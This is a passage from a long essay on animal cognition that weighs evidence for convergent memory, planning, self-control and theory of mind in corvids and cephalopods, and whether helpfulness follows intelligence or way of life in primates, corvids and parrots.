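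Cuttlefish can do something similar. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (*Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, 2021) tested six young adults and six animals near the end of their two-year lives. The cuttlefish learned that after a meal, prawn meat became available again in one hour and live shrimp, which nearly all of them preferred, in three. Each test day the foods were in new places behind identical markers, so a cuttlefish had to remember that morning's arrangement and judge how much time had passed. Both age groups reached the target of eight correct choices in ten. An animal that was guessing would do this in about 5% of runs of ten, but the trials continued until each animal succeeded, so a guesser would have had more than one chance.

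This kind of memory also appears in animals that aren't especially clever. Schnell and colleagues cite positive results in rats, voles and zebrafish, and conflicting results in great apes. Vertebrates may have inherited much of it from a common ancestor. In rats, memory for the order of events depends on the hippocampus, and the neurons around that region have changed little since birds and mammals separated. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus and use a structure called the vertical lobe instead, so they are better evidence of separate evolution than jays, even though the jay experiments are more thorough.

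### Planning for a need that hasn't arrived

A bird that hides food every autumn may be following an instinct rather than planning. One common standard for planning is that the animal must act for a future need it doesn't currently have.

Eight scrub-jays met this standard in another experiment that Pendleton and Clayton describe. The birds spent nights in two rooms, one that always provided breakfast and one that never did. During this phase they had only powdered food, which they couldn't cache, so they couldn't learn from experience that hiding food in either room helped. Then one evening, without warning, they were given whole food items. Although they were already full, they hid about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other. This result alone can't show whether the birds pictured the next morning or followed a simple rule to store food wherever they had once gone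 hungry.

Tool use provides further evidence, though it is disputed. New Caledonian crows choose tools that they will need later in a different setting. Critics doubted that this was planning, and the researchers who studied the crows have published a reply. Ravens have saved tools for future use and tokens for future bartering, but *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* notes that this result can also be interpreted another way.

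No cephalopod has passed a test as strict as the breakfast experiment. Cuttlefish change how they forage when the supply of prey rises and falls in a regular cycle, and they will wait for better prey. But a cuttlefish that waits for a shrimp is choosing how to satisfy a present need, which seems closer to self-control than to planning for a future one.

### Waiting for something better

Researchers usually measure self-control by offering an animal a choice between an acceptable reward now and a better one after a delay. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Eurasian jays waited between 20 and 320 seconds for better food, and the more patient birds also did better across five other cognitive tasks. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), each cuttlefish's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds. The experimenters also taught the cuttlefish that one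 of two signs meant food and then switched the signs, and the animals that waited longest learned better.

The evidence that waiting is linked to learning is weaker than the evidence for the waiting itself. Smithsonian Magazine reports a sample of six juveniles, and Pendleton and Clayton report a correlation of about 0.77. If this is an ordinary correlation across six animals, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.97, so the true relation could be anywhere from absent to nearly perfect. The species also can't be ranked by their waiting times, because the foods and procedures differed.

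Jays and cuttlefish probably became patient for different reasons. Jays cache food, which they couldn't do if they ate everything they found. Cuttlefish spend long periods hidden by camouflage and expose themselves when they feed. The researchers who tested cuttlefish speculate that patience evolved as a by-product of this routine, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory, where the experiment took place. If so, self-control can evolve without the social life that clever birds and mammals share. Experiments on birds alone couldn't have shown this. When *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviewed such experiments, researchers had tested only eight corvid and parrot species, most of which live in groups.

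A much larger comparison, by MacLean and colleagues, covered 567 animals of 36 species. In one test, the animals had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get the food inside, instead of reaching straight for it. In the other, they watched food move from its usual place to a new one and had to stop searching the old place. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and group size was not a strong predictor. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the study's scale but doubts that it explains how self-control evolved, because stopping an unhelpful movement may have little to do with choosing to wait.

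### Tracking what others can see

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing, wanting or believing, to others. It is hard to demonstrate in animals because mental states come with visible signs, and an animal may be responding only to the signs. A jay that hides food out of a rival's view may understand that the rival can see, or may just have learned to be careful when a rival's head points its way.

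Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested how ravens cache food when they can hear another raven but not see one. Ravens first cached food in a room next to another raven, with the windows between the rooms open or covered. When the windows were open, they finished their caches faster and returned less often to improve them. Each raven then learned to look through a peephole in a cover to find food that a person had hidden on the other side. In the final test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played raven sounds. The nine ravens that had completed the training behaved as they had with the windows open, finishing faster and returning less often, as if another bird might be watching.

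None of the ravens had ever seen another bird use a peephole, so they couldn't have been responding to its gaze. They seem to have generalised from what they themselves had seen through the hole. But a peephole shows only part of a room, and as a group the ravens didn't reliably cache food in the hidden part. They made an average of 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

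Scrub-jays tend to move their cached food once they are alone if another bird watched them cache it. In two laboratories, they moved about 28% and 44% of items after being watched, compared with 6–8% after caching in private. They do this if they have stolen food themselves. *After 150 years of watching* gives two possible explanations, that the birds take the watcher's perspective or that they have learned to move food after being watched. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* presents a model that explains the behavior without theory of mind. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that a stress-based model predicts more caching and more return visits under observation, but their ravens made fewer return visits.

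Dolphins also follow attention. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* reports that they understand human pointing, use their own bodies to direct a swimmer to an object, and check whether the swimmer is paying attention. They can also tell what another dolphin is inspecting by listening to the echoes of its sonar. But these skills rely on signals from a partner that is present, and the peephole experiment was designed to rule out such signals. Nobody has shown anything comparable to the ravens' performance in a cephalopod.

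### The proposed tool kit, and what is missing from it

In *The mentality of crows*, Emery and Clayton (2004) proposed that complex cognition depends on a "tool kit" of four abilities. These are, roughly, understanding why things happen (causal reasoning), applying knowledge in new situations (flexibility), thinking about what isn't present (imagination) and anticipating the future (prospection). They argued that complex cognition must have evolved more than once, because corvids and apes share these tools but have very different brains.

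The proposal has held up fairly well for flexibility and prospection, with good evidence from the cricket and breakfast experiments respectively. There is also some evidence for imagination, from the peephole result and from tests in which an animal works out where an unseen object has gone. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of cognition in corvids* that apes, parrots and corvids have all reached the highest stage on a standard scale of such tests, which psychologists first developed for infants.

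The evidence for causal reasoning looks weaker. New Caledonian crows sometimes drop stones into a tube to collapse a platform and release food, without being trained to drop stones. But according to *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, they don't attend to the weight of the objects they drop. They might at first be trying to use the stone as a tool to reach further, or they might have learned that contact with the platform brings food. Neither would require them to understand what makes the platform fall.

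Crows and monkeys also seem to match in more basic capacities, such as working memory. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, showed two crows a set of coloured squares, hid it briefly, and then showed it again with one colour changed. The crows had to peck the changed square. They were right about 95% of the time with two squares and about 57% with five, which suggests that they can hold about four items in mind, like monkeys in a nearly identical task. Estimates for pigeons, from other tasks, are one or two items. A claim about intelligence needs this kind of comparison with a less clever relative, but two crows are a very small sample.

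Some human abilities have hardly evolved in other species. Dolphins have learned to follow artificial languages in which the order of signs matters, but no other species is known to have a language that can express an unlimited range of new ideas. Language also affects other abilities, such as planning. People can plan decades ahead and discuss their plans with one another, whereas a jay may plan for the next morning's food.

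Cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the last one's designs, is also rare. New Caledonian crows may be a partial exception, since they cut tools from pandanus leaves in several designs. Researchers quoted in an account from Reed College think the crows' close family life gives them the prerequisites for such improvement, but that does not show that the crows have achieved it.

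In other respects the octopus has no counterpart among clever birds and mammals. None of them divides control between brain and limbs nearly as much. A severed octopus arm continues to explore in complex ways, because much of the control is in the arm itself. The arms also taste what they touch, and the brain's movement centres lack the orderly map of the body that mammals have.

### Barton and Barrett's objection

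Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that research of this kind overstates how alike clever minds are. They don't deny that crows and apes do similar things, but they object to inferring from this that the animals think in similar ways. They think several separate mistakes encourage that inference.

Researchers who study animal minds start from human abilities. The concepts of planning, reasoning and self-control come from human psychology, particularly from attempts to model human thought on computers. A researcher who looks for them in a crow will describe how closely the crow resembles a person. People call crows "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether apes are "wingless crows, limbed dolphins or bony octopuses". Abilities that humans lack, such as a bat's sonar, tend not to count as cognition.

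Another difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An experiment can show that a jay acts as it would if it had a mental picture of a past event, but this doesn't establish that it has one, and complex behaviour doesn't always need a complex mechanism. Barton and Barrett think this is why disputes about animal minds so rarely end. Researchers respond to each new result with another explanation, then change what evidence they require.

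Barton and Barrett's most ambitious claim is that thinking can't be separated from the body. They argue that brains have no clear division between sensing, thinking and moving. This contradicts the usual view, in which cognition is a separate stage between sensory input and movement that could in principle run in any animal. In primates, visual signals spread through much of the cortex, including areas involved in memory and number, so there is no clear point where seeing stops and thinking starts.

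Human infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often keep reaching there even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Psychologists have usually taken this to show that the infant has no stable idea of the object. Yet an infant who fails may pass when standing up or with weights on its arms, and neither change should matter if the test measures the infant's idea of the object. In a separate experiment, three monkey species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and their reactions depended on whether their own thumbs could make the movements.

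If Barton and Barrett are right, it makes little sense to ask whether an octopus is more intelligent than a crow, because each explores the world in its own way and counting neurons can't put them on one scale. They liken counting neurons to judging engines by the number of cylinders, but consider this too generous an analogy because acceleration, unlike intelligence, is a real quantity. They also think cephalopods are a poor example of convergence. Octopuses have large brains and flexible behaviour, but they mostly live alone and die young, and their nervous systems are organised quite differently from those of vertebrates.

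### How much convergence survives

Experiments can't directly show which mechanism an animal uses, but they can rule some out. The peephole test ruled out responses to gaze, and the cricket test ruled out a fixed rule about when to search for each food. Mistakes are often more informative than successes, because different mechanisms fail in different ways. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* calls the search for these distinctive patterns "signature testing". The crows in that study dropped stones as if they understood the device, but they were indifferent to the stones' weight, which showed that they lacked at least part of that understanding.

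This method sometimes supports Barton and Barrett's view. In the memory task, the crows' performance fell more sharply than the monkeys' when there were more than four items, and Balakhonov and Rose say they can't tell whether the two species share a mechanism.

Differences in mechanism may not matter much to whether intelligence brings values together, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill, however it is produced. If a raven and a chimpanzee can both anticipate theft, they share an ability in the relevant sense even if their brains produce it differently. Barton and Barrett accept this kind of convergence, and they don't object to calling an octopus's behaviour intelligent as long as nobody infers a similar thought process from it.

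Their point about bodies also casts more doubt on failures than on successes. A failed test may mean only that the task suited another species' hands or eyes. They cite an experiment in which New Caledonian crows that had practised following a person's hands were more likely to pass one of the two self-control tests used in the 36-species comparison. Birds' poor scores in that comparison may therefore be weak evidence about their self-control. But jays and cuttlefish have very different bodies and both pass a test of memory for what, where and when, so passing probably doesn't depend on having one particular kind of body.

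The complaint about human-centred research is harder to answer. The raven result is still real, but the list of shared abilities is biased because researchers have looked hard for human abilities in crows and much less hard for crow abilities in humans. Nobody knows what proportion of a clever animal's thinking is shared. Another concern is that Nicola Clayton is an author of the tool-kit proposal, the scrub-jay memory experiments, the cuttlefish memory study and the review that describes many of these results. Her work is careful, but independent replications would be very useful, particularly where a result comes from six or eight animals.

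The best case for convergence is between corvids and apes, in flexible planning and in tracking what rivals know. Cuttlefish fit the pattern in self-control and perhaps in memory. Pendleton and Clayton hesitate to call this convergence, because they think the term implies similar selection pressures, and cuttlefish are largely asocial. But cuttlefish do count if convergence only requires that the abilities evolved separately.

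The evidence so far doesn't show what clever animals want, because memory, foresight and patience help with almost any goal. An animal that remembers where food is can eat it, share it or use it as bait. Natural selection could therefore favour these abilities in both generous and ruthless species.

The same goes for understanding others. Ravens work out what a rival might see to keep food from it. Eurasian jays can tell which food their mate currently prefers if they have seen what it just ate, and males use this when choosing what to feed their mates.

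## Whether helping follows intelligence or way of life

To find out whether clever animals tend to use their abilities to help others, researchers have to give many species the same opportunity to help and see which of them take it. They have done this with primates, corvids and parrots in the group service test, which provides the most direct evidence available on whether concern for others comes with intelligence.

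Earlier experiments couldn't settle the matter because their results depended too much on details of the method. Some used food and others used tokens that the animals could exchange for food, and some researchers chose pairs of animals that already got along. An apparent difference between two species could easily have come from differences in how two laboratories ran their experiments.

### How the group service test works

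*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) describes the version for primates. The whole group stays in its home cage. Outside the wire mesh is a board on sloping rails. An animal can pull a handle to bring the board within reach, but the board slides back when the animal lets go. If the food is beside the handle, the animal can pull with one hand and take the food with the other. If the food is at the far end, more than two arms' lengths away, the animal pulling can only hold the board in place while another member of the group eats.

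The experiment has five steps:

1. The animals get used to the board, which the experimenters fix against the mesh so that anyone can take food from it.
2. The experimenters put out 35 pieces of food, one at a time, and record who gets each piece. An even spread suggests that dominant animals tolerate others near food.
3. Each animal learns to pull the handle and feed itself, and has to succeed at least seven times.
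4. The experimenters move the food to the far end. Five test sessions alternate with five sessions of the *empty control*, in which they go through the same routine but put out no food.
5. In the *blocked control*, they cover the far end with a fine grid, so the animals can see and smell the food but nobody can get it.

The empty control shows how often the animals pull for fun or out of curiosity. The blocked control, in which a grid stops everyone from eating, tests whether an animal keeps pulling because it can't resist the sight of food or hasn't understood that it will never get any. An animal pulling for either reason should pull just as often with the grid in place, while one that was pulling to feed others should gradually give up. Burkart and colleagues ran this control only in groups that were still providing a lot of food at the end of step 4.

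After every fifth trial, the experimenters put food beside the handle again. If the animals still take it, boredom or a full stomach can't explain why they don't feed one another. A group's score is the percentage of trials in which one animal fed another. It covers only the last two test sessions, because by then every animal has had time to learn that pulling gets it no food. For primates, the score counts only providers that pulled significantly more often in the test than in the empty control.

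Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, adapted the device for birds by turning the board into a seesaw. A bird that lands on one perch tips the board and makes food available at a second perch, but can't reach the food itself. If the first bird leaves before another arrives, the food rolls away.

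Critics had objected that the blocked control always comes last, so the animals might have lost interest by then. Horn and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier sessions with both magpie groups. The birds still landed in 92% and 98% of test trials, compared with 12% and 20% of trials without food.

### Brain size and shared childcare in primates

Burkart and colleagues gave the test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, marmosets, macaques, gibbons, chimpanzees and Swiss kindergarten children. They then compared several possible predictors of helping. They used brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability, on the theory that an animal has to understand what others need before it will provide it. They used living in groups that often split up and rejoin as a proxy for self-control, because earlier research had linked the two. Another predictor was how much infant care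 comes from individuals other than the mother.

| Predictor of helping | How far it trails care by non-mothers, humans excluded | Humans included |
|---|---|---|
| Care by non-mothers | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
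| Groups that split and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |

The numbers are differences in the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for complexity. Each of these models has a single predictor, so a difference of *d* means the data are about e^(*d*/2) times as probable under the model based on care as under the other model. For the comparison with brain size, that ratio is e^9.95, or roughly 21,000. With only 14 non-human species, the exact figure isn't reliable, but the model based on care still ranks well ahead.

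Taken alone, brain size had a weak effect. Species with larger brains provided less food, the opposite of what we would expect if the shared-morality claim were true. This is probably because the marmosets and tamarins have small brains and help a great deal. In their last regular session, the lion tamarins fed one another in 98.6% of trials. When Burkart and colleagues analyzed brain size together with care by non-mothers, only care had a significant effect.

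Even with the children included, brain size predicted helping about as poorly as cooperative hunting did, although humans have large brains and help readily. The children's score was within one standard deviation of the line that Burkart and colleagues had fitted to the other primates, so humans helped about as much as their childcare alone would predict.

Capuchins and marmosets are both South American monkeys. Capuchins are the more intelligent of the two, whether judged by brain size or by their much more impressive record with tools, but they are less helpful. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (Brucks, Dam and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results from a test given to both species, in which marmosets provided food in 61% of trials and capuchins in 3%.

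### What corvids and parrots did

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, tested 72 birds of eight species. Brucks and colleagues later used the same device with 39 parrots of four species, 32 of which reached the main test. Both teams chose species that differ in whether they breed cooperatively and whether they nest in colonies. In cooperative breeding, animals other than the parents help to raise the young. In colonial nesting, many pairs nest close together instead of defending separate territories.

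| Species | Birds in group | Cooperative breeding | Nesting | Trials in which one bird fed another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie, group 1 | 5 | Yes | Colonial | 98% |
| Azure-winged magpie, group 2 | 4 | Yes | Colonial | 64% |
| Carrion crow | 6 | Yes | Territorial | 57% |
| Jackdaw | 14 | No | Colonial | 33% |
| Rook | 12 | No | Colonial | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow, group 1 | 3 | Probably not | Territorial | 70% |
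| New Caledonian crow, group 2 | 2 | Probably not | Territorial | 0% |
| Common raven | 9 | No | Territorial | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | 9 | No | Territorial | 16% |
| Siberian jay, two groups | 5 and 3 | No | Territorial | 0% in both |
| Eclectus parrot | 5 | Yes | Territorial | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | 7 | No | Territorial | 94% |
| Galah | 12 | No | Colonial | 78% |
| African grey parrot | 8 | No | Territorial | 25% |

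The corvid and parrot percentages aren't directly comparable. The corvid figures count only food from birds that landed significantly more often in the test than in both controls, while the parrot figures count food from every bird. When Horn and colleagues first reported on the second magpie group, they counted every bird, and the group scored 96% rather than 64%. No African grey met the corvid criterion, so the species would score zero under it.

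A corvid could also land on the perch and wait without a companion coming, so Horn and colleagues counted landings instead of food in their main analysis. They used the 51 birds that had completed training and whose sex they knew. Birds from cooperatively breeding species landed more often than other birds, and males landed more often than females. When they analysed the sexes separately, cooperative breeding predicted landings only in females, and colonial nesting only in males.

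The result for females was unexpected, because in wild carrion crows and magpies most helpers are males. One suggestion is that breeding females depend more on helpers and feed others to give them a reason to stay.

A rougher comparison gives a similar result. Nine of the 27 birds from species that breed cooperatively or nest in colonies passed both controls, compared with three of the 28 birds from species that do neither. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that ravens and large-billed crows are less intelligent than magpies and jackdaws.

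### Three explanations for the pattern

According to the *cooperative breeding hypothesis*, animals that look after other animals' young have to look for chances to help without being asked, and this readiness then extends to the rest of the group. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik proposed it as part of an explanation of how human thinking became so unusual. On this view, our ancestors already had the intelligence of apes when a new way of life, shared childcare, gave them a new motive that changed what they used their intelligence for.

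All three of the cooperatively breeding birds in the table provided a lot of food, which fits the hypothesis. But so did two parrots that don't breed cooperatively, the macaws and the galahs. The macaws may be less of an exception than they seem, because another bird was usually already waiting at the second perch when they provided food. Only 9% of their deliveries began with that perch empty, compared with 100% for the eclectus parrots. If the hypothesis is about unprompted helping, the eclectus parrots fit it and the macaws don't contradict it. The galahs do contradict it, because 86% of their deliveries began with the perch empty.

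According to the *self-domestication hypothesis*, helping is a by-product of natural selection against aggression. As animals become less aggressive, they tolerate one another at close quarters, which makes them more willing to help. Colonial nesting should therefore be associated with helping, as it was in male corvids. Tolerance around food predicted landings in the parrots and weakly predicted helping in the primates.

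The hypothesis does badly with bonobos, the species for which its supporters would have expected it to do best. They have proposed bonobos, which are supposed to be gentler than chimpanzees, as an example of an ape that domesticated itself. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave the test to 13 zoo bonobos. No adult fed another animal, and three youngsters delivered eight grape halves between them over five sessions of 70 trials. The bonobos knew how to work the handle, and the adults were keen to get food for themselves.

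In corvids, tolerance around food didn't predict helping. Large-billed crows shared the food in step 2 more evenly than any other species but rarely provided any in step 4. The measure of tolerance may be flawed, because dominant corvids often leave to cache their food, which gives the others a turn at the board whether or not the dominant birds are tolerant.

The *interdependence hypothesis* is that animals help the partners they rely on. The main evidence comes from Japanese macaques, which live in strict hierarchies where relatives and allies support one another. Earlier tests of captive groups had found no helping. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, offered the test to a semi-free-ranging group of more than 170 monkeys, 25 of which took part. The board brought food to another monkey in 68.8% of trials, even though the group was extremely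 intolerant around food. Monkeys were more likely to feed partners they tolerated close to them, and gave more to relatives.

That score should be discounted somewhat, because it counts food from nine monkeys and only three of them pulled significantly more often in the test than in both controls. Still, as a group the macaques pressed the handle in 88% of test trials and about 35% of control trials, a difference that is hard to explain unless some were doing it to feed others.

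Parrots also gave more to birds they preened and fed in daily life. Surprisingly, they gave less to relatives than to non-relatives. Brucks and colleagues suspect this may reflect the limited choice of mates in a zoo.

The primate study offers less support for this hypothesis. Burkart and colleagues found no general tendency for animals to favour the kind of partner their species bonds with most strongly. In one marmoset group where they could test it, the breeding pair fed each other less than chance would predict. But the experiment isn't well suited to this question, because a provider has little control over who takes the food.

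The three explanations also overlap. Helpers at a nest have to tolerate young that aren't theirs, and parents have to tolerate the helpers. A cooperatively breeding species is both tolerant and interdependent, so we can't tell from its generosity which of the three matters most.

### How much weight the bird results can bear

Both bird studies are small. In the group of three New Caledonian crows, one juvenile provided 95% of the food, and the group of two provided none. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the device, so most of the group could neither give nor receive food. The Siberian jays were the only wild birds in the sample, and they may have scored zero because they had other things to attend to.

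A group's composition can change its score even within one species. Burkart (2015) studied 49 marmosets in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* and found that groups with more female helpers provided less food. If one bird or one sex ratio can change the result that much, one group's score is only a rough guide to its species.

Scores also change over time. When Brucks and colleagues repeated the test two to ten weeks later, the African greys' score rose from 25% to 82.5%, while the galahs' fell from 78% to 47%. Judged on the second round alone, the greys would have seemed generous and the galahs middling.

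Horn and colleagues reran their main model eight times, leaving out a different species each time, to see whether any one species was responsible for the corvid result. Cooperative breeding remained important in six of the eight runs. It became marginal without the large-billed crows, and a model with no predictors was among the best when the jackdaws were left out. A separate model that accounted for shared ancestry estimated the effect of cooperative breeding at about ten extra landings, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 19.9, which only just excludes zero. The result for females was especially fragile, whereas colonial nesting predicted landings in males whichever species they removed.

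In parrots, colonial nesting seemed to have the opposite effect from the one in corvids. Males of the three territorial species landed on the perch an average of 0.38 times per trial, while male galahs, which nest in colonies, landed 0.13 times. Brucks and colleagues suggest that the difference between parrots and corvids may come from which sex defends the nest and which finds the food.

A more mundane explanation is that two birds account for most of the apparent effect of nesting. Only seven territorial males took part, and two of them were eclectus parrots that averaged 0.87 landings per trial. The other five must then have averaged about 0.18, which isn't far from the galahs' average. Eclectus parrots are also the only cooperatively breeding species in the study.

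The statistical model has the same weakness. It estimates the effects of breeding system, nesting and tolerance from only four species, so it could match the four species' averages whichever explanation was true. Even then, the effect of cooperative breeding wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.091). Brucks and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the three effects independently.

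In the control sessions, two galahs and two eclectus parrots also learned to get their own food sooner by repeatedly stepping on and off the perch. Each landing ended a trial, and every five trials were followed by one in which the bird on the perch got food itself. A metal bar just below the device made it easy to step on and off.

Landings of that kind are not evidence of generosity and may have inflated the scores. Without these four birds, the eclectus parrots' deliveries across all five sessions fall from 99% of trials to 49%, and the galahs' from 61% to 52%. Brucks and colleagues say their overall results remain similar. But the four birds include one of the two eclectus males, and the other male landed only 0.5 times per trial.

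Other tests of helping often give different results from this one. African greys readily gave tokens to a partner that could exchange them for food, and blue-headed macaws didn't, which is the reverse of their ranking here. Carrion crows failed a token test but did well on the seesaw, perhaps because the seesaw is easier to understand. Verspeek and colleagues list cooperative breeders that have failed other tests, including meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, and independent breeders that have passed them, including long-tailed macaques and a cichlid fish. Helpfulness may not be a single trait that a species has more or less of.

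### The objection that shared childcare evolved only twice in primates

Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe have been the main critics of the cooperative breeding hypothesis. In *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?* (2015), they found no compelling evidence that cooperative breeders have special mental abilities or need them. Burkart and van Schaik replied, and Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues answered in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (2016).

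One of their points weakens the primate result. Apart from humans, the only primates that breed cooperatively are the callitrichids, the family of marmosets and tamarins. The primate study included three callitrichid species, but they probably inherited cooperative breeding from a common ancestor, so by the rule for counting origins they are one case and humans are the other. Callitrichids also share small brains and the highest reproductive output of any primates, and we can't tell from a correlation across species which of their unusual traits made them helpful.

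The critics also object that Burkart and colleagues measured care by anyone other than the mother, which includes fathers. Care by fathers is common in species where only the parents help, so an effect found with this measure could come from fathers instead of cooperative breeding. Horn and colleagues avoided this problem in corvids, where fathers always help, by considering only whether birds other than the parents also help.

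Burkart and van Schaik, in a reply quoted by Thornton and colleagues, accept that cooperative breeding poses no distinct cognitive challenge. They say the hypothesis was always about motives. Caring for others' young requires tolerance and a readiness to help, and better performance on social tasks may follow as a side effect. They also suggest the hypothesis may hold only for primates.

Much of the dispute is about whether shared childcare makes animals cleverer, and the critics seem to be right that it doesn't. Callitrichids, which share childcare, have had some 20 million years to evolve large brains and haven't done so. But if cooperative breeding changes motives and leaves intelligence alone, then helping and intelligence have different causes, which counts against the claim that intelligence leads to a shared morality.

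Restricting the hypothesis to primates is a weaker defence, since it confines the evidence to the group with only two cases. There is some further support in the original study, where care by non-mothers varied by degrees even among primates that don't breed cooperatively, and the human score fitted a line drawn without the human data. But the birds are a better answer because they add separate origins of cooperative breeding. The eclectus parrot is certainly one, and the corvids add one or two more, depending on whether magpies and carrion crows inherited it from a common ancestor. That makes four or five cases, all with high scores, although each bird case rests on one or two captive groups.

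Thornton and colleagues also doubt that the test measures anything marmosets do in the wild, where adults give food almost entirely to the young, mostly by letting them take it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, a later defence, describes adults that hold out food, call, and wait for the young to fetch it. This doesn't show that adults provide food to other adults, but all five marmoset groups in the primate study consisted of adults, so the marmosets that provided food there gave it to other adults. Adults may rarely feed each other in the wild, but their motive to provide food evidently isn't limited to feeding infants.

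### What this means for the shared-morality claim

If the shared-morality claim is true, clever species should help even where their way of life gives them no special reason to. Ravens are a good test because they are among the cleverest birds and defend territories when they breed. They provided food in 21% of trials, and only one of the seven that completed the training passed both controls. Ravens have also failed to help in several other kinds of experiment. Bonobos and capuchins, which are also clever, gave almost nothing.

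Marmosets, by contrast, are helpful without being especially clever, so intelligence is neither enough to produce this kind of helping nor necessary for it. That conclusion is considerably safer than any of the three explanations for what does produce it, because it doesn't depend on whether colonial nesting matters or on how to count the eclectus parrots.

The parrots are the best evidence that helping follows intelligence. All four species provided some food, and three provided a lot, including two that don't breed cooperatively. Clever birds may tend to help, with ravens as an exception, but testing this would require trying the seesaw with less clever birds such as pigeons or chickens. Every bird species in these studies belongs to a clever family, and neither bird study used brain size as a predictor, so only the primate results directly compare cleverer animals with less clever relatives.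 None of these studies includes dolphins, elephants or octopuses.

An animal may also help another without caring about it. In many cooperatively breeding species, helpers raise their own relatives, and *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* points out that others sometimes punish those who don't help. A motive that evolved because it benefited the helper's genes can still be sincere. But an animal that helps to avoid punishment has an instrumental goal, and the group service test can't always distinguish this from a wish to see others fed.

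The test also covers only one kind of helping, providing food that nobody has asked for. Helping in response to a visible need may follow a different pattern across species. Verspeek and colleagues suggest that it requires an animal to understand what another is trying to do, which could explain why researchers have found sustained helping of this kind in great apes, dolphins and elephants. If so, intelligence may affect whether an animal can recognise that another needs help, even if its way of life has more influence on whether it helps.

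## Whether fairness and sympathy recur

Clever animals might share other social motives even if they don't share a readiness to feed one another. One candidate is the simplest ingredient of fairness, minding when a companion gets more for the same work. Another is sympathy, which here means being moved by a companion's distress. A decade ago fairness looked promising, because researchers had reported it in monkeys, apes, crows and dogs. The evidence for it now looks much weaker, while the evidence for sympathy has held up better.

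### The capuchin experiment and the empty cage

Inequity aversion is a negative response to receiving less, or more, than a partner does. *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003) was the first experimental paper to report it in animals. Two capuchin monkeys sat in adjoining cages separated by mesh. The experimenter gave each monkey in turn a small rock, held out a hand for it, and gave the monkey food if it returned the rock. All the monkeys preferred grapes to cucumber, but they would normally return the rock for cucumber.

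| Condition | What the partner did | What the subject did |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Traded for cucumber | Traded for cucumber |
| Inequality | Traded for a grape | Traded for cucumber |
| Free grape | Received a grape without trading | Traded for cucumber |
| Empty cage | Absent, but the experimenter put a grape where it usually sat | Traded for cucumber |

These monkeys ordinarily failed to return the rock in less than 5% of trials. In the three conditions with grapes, they often kept the rock or refused the cucumber, and sometimes threw one or the other out of the cage. They refused most often when the partner got a grape without doing anything for it. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that inequity aversion probably evolved well before humans. But the result comes from only five females, because the five males in the preliminary tests didn't react to inequality.

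A simpler explanation is disappointment. A monkey that has just seen a grape may find cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. The empty cage is meant to separate the two explanations. A monkey that minds what its partner gets should refuse more often when the partner eats the grape than when the grape is put in an empty cage, while a disappointed monkey should refuse about equally often in both cases.

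The 2003 results were ambiguous on this point. Refusals were also more frequent with the empty cage, and Brosnan and de Waal explicitly report only the free-grape condition as differing from it. Their best evidence that the partner mattered was that refusals fell over the course of the empty-cage sessions and rose in the others. But with five monkeys, the test they used for these trends couldn't have produced a p-value below 0.06. Monkeys may also be uneasy when alone, so in later experiments Brosnan's team kept the partner present, showed both monkeys a grape and then gave both cucumber.

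Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the explanations another way in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, by having either a person or a machine hand out the food, with a partner present or absent. The chimpanzees refused food more often when a person handed it out, whether or not a partner was present. They seemed disappointed in a person who could have treated them better. The Royal Society's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional* describes a later experiment that supports this interpretation. Chimpanzees reacted less negatively to the worse food when they could see that the person couldn't reach the better food.

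Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, object that this explanation isn't really simpler, because the chimpanzee has to realise that the person could have done better. They add that such a chimpanzee might still feel unfairly treated. It may, but it would be objecting to how the person treated it, without comparing its share with a companion's.

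### The reanalysis of 60,430 observations

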